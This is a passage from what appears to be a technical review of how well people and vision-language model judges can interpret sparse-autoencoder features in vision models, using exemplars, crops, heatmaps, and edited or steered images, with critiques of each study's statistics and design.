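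People's choices also suggest that they relied partly on what stood out. Zimmermann and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. If two people would agree on half the trials by chance but agree on 70 percent, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. No average value exceeded 0.40. Among the simple rules, participants agreed most with one that picks the copy hiding the less eye-catching part, based on a model of where people look in a photograph.

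People who had seen exemplars also agreed with one another more than people who had seen optimized images did. Optimized images therefore seem to have left more room for different interpretations, although the two groups were about equally accurate. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that people use natural images more consistently because they are used to them.

### Exemplars with one sharp square

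The blurred exemplars are the closest this experiment came to testing crops. For each exemplar, a program blurred everything except one square of 90 by 90 pixels. It chose the position that gave the channel its highest value, so the square's location depends on what causes the response, as it does for a crop centred on an attribution map. The square is slightly smaller than the 96-pixel crops discussed earlier. The blur left the rest of the scene recognizable but removed its details.

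Participants in this group saw nine examples with the important region marked, then had to find the corresponding region in a new photograph. They did no better than people who saw the same examples without blur. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether isolating a region helps people find where a convolutional channel responds, and it does not support the idea.

The reason is unclear. Nine complete photographs may already make the theme obvious enough, or a sharp square covering 16 percent of the image may still contain too much. The task may also have left little room for improvement, since the two experts, who had designed it, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants. The experts also repeated the same trials for each kind of reference and did the blurred condition last, so by then they had seen every photograph several times.

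Fel and colleagues also marked the important region, by adding transparency to their MACO images, and this made no significant difference in this task either. But a faded synthetic image doesn't show where a feature responds in a photograph, and neither study included a heatmap laid over a photograph.

### The size of the square

Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that covers of a fixed size and shape limit how precisely the experiment can hide the part of an image that drives a channel. Suppose a channel responds to a dog's eye that is 15 pixels wide. A 90-pixel square over the eye also hides the muzzle and probably an ear. Participants who think the channel responds to eyes, faces or dogs will all pick the right copy, so the test can't distinguish between these interpretations. Optimized images are supposed to help people do that, but a test with such large squares is unlikely to detect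 whether they do.

If a channel responds to a widespread texture, such as rippled water, the square leaves most of the texture visible wherever it is placed, so the two copies of the image activate the channel almost equally. The trial still has a correct answer, but even someone who understands the channel perfectly may have to guess.

The experiment measured how clear-cut each trial was by dividing the difference between the two copies' values by the original photograph's value. If the original has a value of 8.0 and the copies have 7.6 and 6.0, the relative difference is 1.6/8.0 = 0.2. The relative differences varied widely, although all the photographs were among those that activated the channel most. People tended to do better when the relative difference was larger, and this tendency was clearer in one branch of the network than in the other.

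Scores also varied much more between channels than between formats. For most channels, accuracy was close to chance or just above it. People did well on a channel in the eighth layer that seems to respond to yellow and black patterns, but scored clearly below 50 percent on one in the second layer. Scores that low suggest the pictures, or people's habits, led them to the wrong part of the photograph.

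A partly covered photograph might also activate the network in ways an ordinary photograph doesn't. To check this, Zimmermann and colleagues compared the network's five most likely labels before and after covering part of each image. The two sets of labels overlapped for 97.8 percent of the images, so the squares probably didn't disrupt the network's output badly. This is a weaker check on the 18 channels, because individual channels can change a lot while a label stays the same.

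### Clicking on a new photograph

In a click experiment by Colin and colleagues, participants saw a MACO image for an SAE feature, nine exemplars, and a RISE heatmap for each exemplar on each trial. They then clicked where they expected the feature to appear in a new photograph. In a separate experiment, people saw the same three kinds of picture and described the feature in one sentence. About 440 people took part in the two experiments and gave more than 15,000 responses. The analysis includes about 13,400 of these, from the 377 people who passed the checks.

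The study compared six vision transformers. The small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B were trained on labelled photographs, CLIP and SigLIP on images with captions, and DINOv2 and DINOv3 on images alone. The last four are often called foundation models because people use them as a starting point for many tasks.

To choose comparable features, the researchers used the same 559 photographs for every model, with each photograph from a different broad category. For each photograph, they selected the three features that contributed most to a classifier's prediction, excluding features active on more than 10 percent of patches. This gave 1,677 trials per model, covering between 545 and 1,305 different features. Most features therefore received only a few clicks, so the results are more informative about models than about single features. A pilot study supported this choice because testing more features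 gave a steadier score for the model than testing the same features more often.

### How a click becomes a score

Each click is scored against a slightly smoothed RISE map of the new photograph. Let p be the share of pixels whose value is no higher than the value at the click, and p_μ the same share for the map's average value. The score is

s = 0.5 × p / p_μ, if p is below p_μ

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) / (1 − p_μ), otherwise

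Suppose the map is bright on a dog's muzzle and dull elsewhere, so that 70 percent of the pixels lie below its average and p_μ is 0.70. A click on the edge of the muzzle, where the map is brighter than at 85 percent of the pixels (p = 0.85), scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75. A click on the lawn at p = 0.35 scores 0.5 × 0.35/0.70 = 0.25, and a click on the brightest pixel scores 1.

The formula uses p_μ because heatmaps differ in shape. If the map were more even and its average lay at 0.55, the click at 0.85 would score 0.83 instead of 0.75. Colin and colleagues call a score of 0.5 chance, because it is what a click on a pixel of average value receives. But that isn't the average score of someone who clicks at random. For such a person, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected score is

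p_μ × 0.25 + (1 − p_μ) × 0.75 = 0.75 − 0.5 p_μ

Random clicks have an expected score of 0.40 when p_μ is 0.70, but only 0.30 on a very concentrated map with p_μ at 0.90. They therefore score lower on features with a small bright spot than on features with an even map, so the chance score differs slightly between models.

People who guess probably don't click at random, though. Features that matter for classifying a photograph often lie on its main object, so someone who ignores the reference pictures and clicks on the object may score well above 0.5. The 2021 experiment measured this kind of guessing with a group that saw no reference pictures. Colin and colleagues don't describe a similar group, so it's hard to tell how much of a high score comes from understanding the feature.

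### Results for six models

The table gives the median click score multiplied by 100, the plausibility and agreement of people's descriptions, and people's confidence in those descriptions. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between a description and crops from the feature's exemplars. A description paired with another feature's crops scores about 0.19. Agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature.

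| Model | Clicks | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

People usually clicked in the right general area for all six models. If p_μ is 0.70, a score of 86 means a click on a pixel hotter than about 92 percent of the image, and a score of 71 means one hotter than about 83 percent. The models rank similarly on clicks and descriptions, with a correlation of 0.84 between click scores and plausibility. But Colin and colleagues show some individual features that people could find but not describe well, and some that people could describe but not find.

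DINOv2 has the highest confidence ratings and the lowest click score. The ratings come from the description experiment, so they measure how sure people were about what a feature represents, not about where they clicked. A viewer who is sure what a feature represents may still be poor at finding it in a new photograph. However, the differences in confidence are small, with less than a third of a point between the highest and lowest models.

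Whether DINOv2 ranks last for clicks also depends on the heatmaps used to score them. Colin and colleagues rescored the same clicks with heatmaps from HSIC, the other attribution method that alters parts of the image.

| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
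| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |

ViT-B stays first, but DINOv3 and CLIP overtake ViT-S, and SigLIP falls below DINOv2. The rank correlation between the two orders is 0.71, which is not statistically significant with only six models (p = 0.11). The paper concludes that the broad ordering stays the same. That is fair for ViT-B and the two weakest models, but the order within the middle three and within the bottom two is unsettled.

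### Concentrated and spread-out features

Colin and colleagues looked for properties of the models that go with high scores. Performance on three standard vision tasks didn't predict them. The best predictor was locality, meaning how strongly a feature's heatmaps concentrate on a few pixels. They measured it with the Hoyer index. For a map with n values x_i, none of them negative, it is

H = (√n − Σ x_i / √(Σ x_i²)) / (√n − 1)

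For a 14 by 14 map, √n is 14. If a single patch is active, the ratio of the two sums is 1 and H is 13/13 = 1. If 49 patches are equally active and the rest are zero, the ratio is 49/7 = 7 and H is 7/13, or 0.54. If all 196 patches are equal, H is 0.

Models with more concentrated maps had higher click scores, with a correlation of 0.91 (p = 0.011). The correlation with plausibility was 0.99, and with agreement 0.82. This makes sense, because a small bright spot gives viewers something definite to look for, but with a diffuse map they have to guess what the bright regions have in common. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored almost nine points higher than DINOv2.

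Six models are very few for such a claim. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.91 among six points is compatible with a true value between about 0.4 and 0.99. The paper calls its figures Spearman correlations, which use only the order of the models. But with six models and no ties, a Spearman correlation can't be 0.91, since the nearest possible values are 0.89 and 0.94. The figure is therefore probably an ordinary correlation, which one or two extreme models can influence heavily. The researchers also tested several other properties of the same six models, which made it more likely that at least one would correlate well by chance.

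Noise in the RISE maps may produce part of the relationship between locality and click scores. It makes a map look more spread out, which lowers H, and it can put low values where the feature's evidence lies, so that a sensible click gets a poor score. A model with noisier maps would then have both low locality and low click scores, even if people understood its features well. Agreement between descriptions is less affected by this problem because its score doesn't use a heatmap, although participants saw RISE maps before they wrote. It correlates with locality in the same direction, but more weakly.

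The Hoyer index also ignores arrangement, so four active patches get the same value whether they are in the four corners of the image or next to one another. As a second measure, Colin and colleagues tested how well the heatmaps compress as image files, because grouped regions compress better than scattered ones. More compressible maps went with higher click scores, but the correlation was not significant (−0.64, p = 0.17). The evidence is therefore better for features that use few pixels than for features that occupy a single spot.

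### Three kinds of picture at once

The click experiment can't show which format helps people locate a feature, because every participant saw exemplars, heatmaps and an optimized (MACO) image on every trial. Some participants may have looked only at the heatmaps while others ignored them, and the scores don't measure how much the MACO images helped, if at all.

The heatmaps also have an advantage in this design because the same method, RISE, is used to make them and to score the clicks. Participants could learn what RISE tends to mark, including any systematic errors. All six models lost between 6 and 14 points when HSIC replaced RISE in the scoring, though some of that drop could come from errors in the HSIC maps.

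With RISE scoring, people also earn points for finding the cause of a response, even where the feature's value is low. For example, a participant who clicks on the rabbit for the "Elsewhere" feature for rabbits gets a high score, although the feature's value there is zero.

The study compared crops with full exemplars only when a program, CLIP, scored the descriptions. In one example, the researchers wrote a general description of a feature, "stingray", and a more specific one, "stingray's bulging eyes". Both scored 0.312 with full images, but with crops the specific description scored higher, at 0.290 compared with 0.261.

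The researchers chose this example to illustrate the point, and such differences hardly affected the models' overall scores. The ranking of the models also stayed the same with crops of 64, 128 or 160 pixels instead of 96.

### Rating sixteen regions

In a 2026 user study, Chiaburu and colleagues compared people's predictions of where a feature responds with the feature's actual values. The study began with 21 people and covered two SAE features of DINOv2 on bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants first saw five exemplars, each overlaid with a 4 by 4 grid that had a score of 0, 1 or 2 printed in every cell, and described what the feature responded to. They then scored all 16 cells in each of ten new photographs, five that activate the feature strongly and five random ones. The researchers used only two features because the whole task took 25 minutes on average.

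The study measures success by the correlation between the predicted and true scores. Correlation isn't affected by the overall level of the scores, so someone whose predictions are all one point too high still gets a perfect result. The average correlation was 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, with standard deviations between people of 0.15 and 0.31. So some people predicted the location of water very well, while others did poorly.

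Most participants named the features correctly, and the researchers concluded that predicting the scores was noticeably harder than naming the feature. Someone who knows that a feature responds to branches can still be unsure whether it responds to thin twigs, a blurred branch in the background, or a cell that is mostly sky. One participant noticed the branches but thought the response might also be related to the bird's habitat or size.

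The printed scores may have helped people name the features. Every photograph in the collection shows a bird, but both features respond to the background, and most people avoided naming the bird. Naming it would have been the kind of mistake that Ferrando and colleagues found in a vision-language model. But no group saw the photographs without the scores, so the study can't show that the scores helped.

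Six of the 20 new photographs had a true score of zero in every cell, which made the correlation undefined, so the researchers analysed them separately. Seven of the 16 people in the analysis gave zeros in every cell for all or almost all of these photographs, and those seven had also written more detailed descriptions. The other nine more often marked a response where there was none. A vague idea of a feature may lead people to see it in too many places, but seven people are too few to be confident of this. Some of these photographs may also have contained weak responses that disappeared when the researchers averaged and rounded the values.

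The results probably overstate how well an average viewer would do. The researchers removed five of the original 21 participants because their descriptions of both features were missing or too vague, so the scores come from people who had at least some idea of what each feature was. The two features also had simple names and were among those with the highest activations. A language model that read captions of the image regions did better than the average participant on both features, with correlations of 0.66 and 0.88.

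### The comparison nobody seems to have made

A limited search of preprints found no experiment that assigned people to see whole images, crops or overlays for the same features and then scored their predictions of where the features would respond. Such an experiment may exist. Several studies are similar but don't compare these three kinds of picture.

In *Understanding Inhibition Through Maximally Tense Images* (2024), people saw six crops that strongly activate a feature and picked which of nine other crops they thought would activate it most. Everyone saw crops, and nobody had to locate the feature in a larger image. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), crowd workers looked at heatmaps for several photographs of one class and judged whether they all highlighted the same thing. This tests whether a feature's location is consistent across images, but not whether people can predict it. The CRAFT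 experiment compared crops with and without location maps, but scored people's predictions of a classifier's decisions, not of where a feature responds.

The missing experiment would need groups that differ only in the picture format they see, plus one group that sees no pictures of the feature. Everyone would click on the same new photographs. The researchers would score each click twice, once against the feature's activation map and once against an attribution map made with a different method from the pictures. People who see an overlay of activation values learn where the value is high, so they could do best on the first score and badly on the second, especially for late transformer features whose activation peaks away from the part of the image that causes it.

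## Adding weakly activating images and edited images

A heatmap overlay can show exactly where a feature responds without showing which property it detects. Suppose two SAE features both peak on the dog's ear, one because the ear is brown and the other because its hair is curly. If most brown ears in the dataset are also curly, both features get nearly the same exemplars, crops and heatmaps. A sharper heatmap wouldn't help, because the colour and the texture occupy the same pixels. Researchers can tell the two features apart by adding photographs that don't activate a given feature, or edits to a single photograph that raise or lower its activation.

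### Photographs that leave the feature inactive

An inactive image is most helpful when it shares a lot with the exemplars. If the feature doesn't activate on a smooth brown leather sofa, "brown" is probably the wrong name for it, and if it doesn't activate on a white poodle, "curly hair" is probably wrong. An inactive photograph of an aircraft doesn't help rule out either name.

Some automatic labelling methods already contrast the most and least activating images. *CoSy* (2024) describes one called FALCON, which matches crops from the most activating images with a large collection of captions, then drops any concept it also finds in the least activating images. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) labels neurons in the monkey visual system by giving a language model captions of the 15 most and 15 least activating images and asking which visual properties distinguish the two sets.

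### Changing one feature and decoding the image

Gu and colleagues create the contrast themselves. They take the patch tokens of a photograph from the second-to-last layer of a vision transformer and multiply one feature's value by a factor γ. The new token at patch p is

h′_p = h_p + (γ − 1) z_{p,k} w_k

where z_{p,k} is the value of feature k at that patch, and w_k is the vector that the SAE's decoder adds to a token for each unit of the feature. If the feature has the value 8.0 on the ear, γ = 0 subtracts 8 w_k and removes the feature, γ = 2 adds 8 w_k and doubles it, and γ = 1 changes nothing.

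The formula adds the change to the original token, because replacing the token with the SAE's approximate reconstruction would also change parts of the image unrelated to the feature. The researchers edit only the patches that hold most of the feature's activation, chosen by the 80 percent rule described earlier. The edited tokens then pass through the last transformer layer, where self-attention can carry the change to other patches.

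To turn the tokens back into a picture, Gu and colleagues use a separate network, the decoder from *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026), which builds images from the tokens of a frozen vision model. According to *RAE-AR* (2026), researchers train this kind of decoder by penalizing differences from the original image, both pixel by pixel and in a measure of perceptual similarity, and by rewarding pictures that a second network classifies as real. That reward may lead the decoder to add plausible detail that wasn't in the original, so viewers should compare the edited pictures with each other or with an unedited reconstruction, not with the photograph. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) describes an earlier example of decoding altered tokens, in which certain rotations of a model's tokens shifted the colours of the decoded image.

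For one bird feature, the top and low-activating images suggested that it detects pale tail feathers, but it could also have been detecting the tail's pose, the tail's prominence or a bird in flight. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail became brighter and whiter, which favours colour over the other three explanations.

### A test with matched pairs

To find out whether such edits help, Gu and colleagues gave a judge different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two new photographs activates it more. The judge was OpenAI's model GPT-5.6-Terra, and no people took part. They used two vision models, DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, and four datasets: two of birds (NABirds and CUB), one of cars, and ImageNet. For each of the eight combinations of model and dataset, they drew 1,000 features at random from those that passed their filters and chose five pairs of photographs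 per feature.

The two photographs in a pair had to be more similar, by the vision model's measure, than 99 percent of random pairs. The feature's activation on one photograph also had to be less than 15 percent of its activation on the other. The similarity makes it much harder to answer by elimination than in the human forced-choice tests, because a scene that rules out one photograph usually rules out the other too.

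The table gives the percentage of correct answers; guessing would give 50%. The text was a one-sentence description that the same model had written from the top exemplars.

| Dataset and model | Text | Top exemplars | Top and edits | Top and low | Top, low and edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NABirds, DINOv3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.2 | 73.0 | 74.8 |
| NABirds, SigLIP 2 | 59.8 | 61.0 | 63.8 | 67.9 | 69.2 |
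| CUB, DINOv3 | 59.0 | 64.3 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| CUB, SigLIP 2 | 59.1 | 63.1 | 64.8 | 69.7 | 71.1 |
| Cars, DINOv3 | 61.5 | 67.4 | 68.4 | 73.2 | 74.3 |
| Cars, SigLIP 2 | 61.4 | 65.5 | 66.0 | 69.4 | 71.0 |
| ImageNet, DINOv3 | 74.1 | 74.7 | 71.4 | 76.9 | 76.2 |
| ImageNet, SigLIP 2 | 71.1 | 71.8 | 72.3 | 73.5 | 73.9 |

Low-activating images helped more than edits in every row. On NABirds with DINOv3, adding them raised the score by 6.7 points over the top exemplars alone, while adding edits raised it by 1.9. This is a little surprising, because an SAE feature's lowest-activating images should be close to a random selection. The explanation is probably that the datasets are narrow. In a collection of birds, a random photograph without the feature still shows a bird, so the contrast rules out everything that birds have in common. On ImageNet, where random photographs vary much more, low-activating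 images added only about 2 points.

The gains from edits are small enough that noise matters. The paper gives no error bars, but with 5,000 pairs, a score near 70 percent has a margin of error of about 1.3 points either way, even if we treat the pairs as independent. The evidence that edits help is stronger than the evidence for how much they help, since they raised accuracy in seven of the eight rows, both with and without low-activating images.

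The exception is ImageNet with DINOv3, where adding edits lowered accuracy from 74.7 to 71.4 percent when the judge otherwise had only top exemplars, and from 76.9 to 76.2 percent when it also had low-activating images. Gu and colleagues point out that ImageNet's broad categories make the right photograph easier to identify, which would explain a small gain but not a loss of 3.3 points. Many ImageNet features may stand for whole kinds of object, which exemplars already show well, so a slightly distorted reconstruction may mostly distract the judge. The SAE for this combination also reconstructed its tokens less accurately than the other DINOv3 SAEs, and its directions may be less clean.

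The study also has no control for the extra pictures. The judge saw two more pictures per example when it saw edits, and no trials used edits of an unrelated feature or unedited reconstructions instead. Such trials would show whether the gain comes from editing the feature itself.

### Overlays, outlines and sentences

In a smaller test on 200 NABirds features, Gu and colleagues compared two ways of marking where a feature is active in the top exemplars. The judge was right 70.6 percent of the time with heatmap overlays and 67.0 percent with coloured outlines around the most active patches. When the judge also saw edited images, the scores were 72.1 percent with heatmaps and 70.5 percent with outlines.

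The overlay's tint mattered little here, because the judge also saw an unmarked copy of each photograph. But the 3.6-point lead comes from only 1,000 pairs, and the choice of features can change scores by more than 3.6 points. Top exemplars with overlays scored 66.3 percent in the main test, 70.6 percent in this one and 63.4 percent in a third, all with the same dataset and vision model.

The test included no unmarked exemplars, so it can't show how much either format adds. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) came closer to measuring this, using a model that wrote descriptions of features and then checked them on other samples. In early results, adding heatmaps typically raised the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, by about 0.2. But those heatmaps showed the model's attention, not the feature's values.

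The third test, also on 200 NABirds features, compared pictures with sentences written from the same pictures.

| Evidence | Sentence | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Top exemplars | 62.9 | 63.4 |
| Top and edits | 64.7 | 65.4 |
| Top and low | 67.3 | 69.4 |
| Top, low and edits | 67.1 | 72.9 |

The sentence column is a stricter test of whether the evidence leads to a correct idea of the feature, because a judge that reads only a sentence can't match new photographs to examples. Low-activating images helped on this test too, raising the score by 4.4 points over top exemplars. Edits improved the sentences when the model had only top exemplars, but not when it also had low-activating images. When the judge saw the pictures instead, adding edits to both kinds of image raised the score by another 3.5 points. The edits may have shown something too fine for one sentence, as Gu and colleagues suggest,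 or they may have helped the judge compare appearances without giving it a better idea of the feature.

The usual scores for descriptions did not reflect these differences. The CLIP similarity between sentences and image regions stayed between 0.202 and 0.204 whichever pictures the sentences came from. Colin and colleagues used a measure close to this one for people's descriptions.

### Does the edit change the feature?

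An edited picture is good evidence only if the visible change reflects a change in the feature. Gu and colleagues checked this by running the decoded picture back through the vision model and the SAE, then comparing the feature's value with its value for an unedited reconstruction. The value moved in the intended direction only 64.4 percent of the time.

They also tested whether the value rose at every step as γ went from 0 through 0.5, 1 and 2 to 4, and it did for 63.1 percent of feature-photograph pairs. In a pair that passes this test, every edit moves the value in the right direction. If the researchers applied the test as strictly as they define it, these pairs account for nearly all of the 64.4 percent, and almost every edit in the remaining third of pairs failed. Failures would then be easy to screen out, because a researcher could run each edited picture through the model and discard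 those in which the feature's value didn't move in the right direction. The paper gives no accuracy for edits that passed such a check, and they might help a judge much more than the average edit does.

A low success rate is not unusual for this kind of intervention. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10 to 15 percent of neurons and SAE features in CLIP were steerable. They measured effects on the model's output, so their figure is not directly comparable to the 64.4 percent.

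Edits of class-token features did better, at 87.0 percent. The decoder builds its picture from patch tokens alone, so the researchers have to change a class-token feature through the patches. They compute the gradient g_p of the feature with respect to each patch token, choose the K patch features that are both active in the image and influential, and move each selected patch along

v_p = Σ_k (g_p · w_k) w_k

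where the sum runs over the chosen features. Moving the patches along the gradient itself would be simpler, but the result often doesn't survive decoding. With an edit of 3 percent of the tokens' overall size, the plain gradient raised the target feature by 342.5 inside the model. After decoding and re-encoding, the feature was 18.5 lower than without the edit, because the picture had collapsed into strange colours. The combination of 256 patch features raised it by 99.8 inside the model and still by 33.9 afterwards.

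### Features and viewers outside the test

The benchmark excludes features with more than 20 percent of their activation on the background, so it doesn't test whether edits help with most "Elsewhere" features or with features for branches or water. Its scores, like those from the human forced-choice tests, also don't measure whether the judge knew where the feature responds.

A model may also read the pictures differently from a person. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) found that people generally read charts better than models did, and that models did not always fail on the questions people found hard. Heatmaps are not charts, but they also encode numbers in colour. *Letting the neural code speak* uses captions because vision-language models struggle to reason across many images at once. In the fullest version of the test by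 Gu and colleagues, each example had up to five pictures: the photograph, its overlay, a low-activating image and two reconstructions. People might learn more from these pictures than the model did, or they might tire of looking at so many.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports that explanations can mislead models that judge answers about images. The study kept the image, question and answer the same and varied only the explanation. An edited image is also a kind of explanation, so a vivid but wrong one could mislead a judge too.

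### Pushing a photograph towards a feature

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) edits the photograph directly, without a decoder. It uses the same optimization as for synthetic images but starts from a photograph x₀ instead of noise, and it adds a penalty for moving too far from it:

x* = argmax over x of a(x) − λ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖

Here a(x) is the feature's value and f gives the activations of an early layer. The program applies the same random crops and noise to both images at each step.

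The penalty compares activations because a pixel-based penalty allows faint patterns to spread over the whole picture. For example, two plain grey images might have brightness 0.4 and 0.5, and a third might have alternating stripes of both. Pixel by pixel, the striped image is closer to each plain image than the plain images are to each other, but a viewer sees the striped one as the odd one out. Early layers also respond strongly to the stripes, so a penalty that compares their activations discourages such patterns.

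An accentuated photograph can suggest content that was not in the original. When the researchers pushed a photograph of an iguana towards the class "school bus", the picture changed a great deal, even though the network had found nothing like a bus in it. They therefore recommend showing the changes only where an attribution map marks the feature as present, and using the same scale for all images so that weak responses stay hidden. For channels inside a convolutional network, they use the activation map itself as the mask.

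This method has been tested with people, unlike the edits by Gu and colleagues. The test covered 50 units of InceptionV1, with nearly 100 people in each of three groups. On each trial, people chose between two image crops. Only one activated the unit, although the network's representations of the two were about equally similar to that of a target crop. People who saw no explanation were right 50.3 percent of the time, compared with 55.9 percent for those who saw one exemplar and 58.4 percent for those who saw the accentuated target.

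The paper reports p = 0.021 for the advantage of accentuation. But each group's score has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test probably treated participants, not units, as the sample. If so, the 2.5-point lead might disappear with 50 other units. The design also puts exemplars at a disadvantage, because the researchers chose targets that activated the unit strongly but were as unlike the exemplar as possible. This is a reasonable way to test explanations of unusual responses, but it doesn't show that one accentuated photograph is better than the usual nine exemplars.

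### Describing a steered image in words

Ferrando and colleagues also intervene on a feature, but their method produces a sentence instead of an image. They steer a blank white image and prompt a vision-language model to describe it. They add α w_k to every token with the same strength α, whereas Gu and colleagues add the direction only where the feature was already active. The resulting description therefore contains no information about location.

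The study included a control, which the test of edited pictures lacks, and it showed that the descriptions depend on the feature. For 1,000 features, the researchers repeated the earlier generated-image test with descriptions produced by steering with the real feature, a random direction or another feature's direction. The generated images activated the feature more than random photographs did 69 percent of the time when the description came from the real feature, but only 44 to 45 percent of the time when it came from either of the other directions.

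Steering worked best in combination with exemplars. Gemma 3's success rate rose from 79 to 84 percent when it saw the top five images with heatmaps while the researchers steered it towards the feature. But the combination only reduced the 125 errors described earlier, in which the model named an animal when the feature responds to the background, to 117, whereas covering the inactive patches had removed most of them.

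The describing model can also add content of its own. Without steering, two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described the blank image as an empty white space, but the largest described a stylized bird in flight. A researcher who gets "bird" as the label for a steered feature should therefore run the same prompt without steering before accepting that label.
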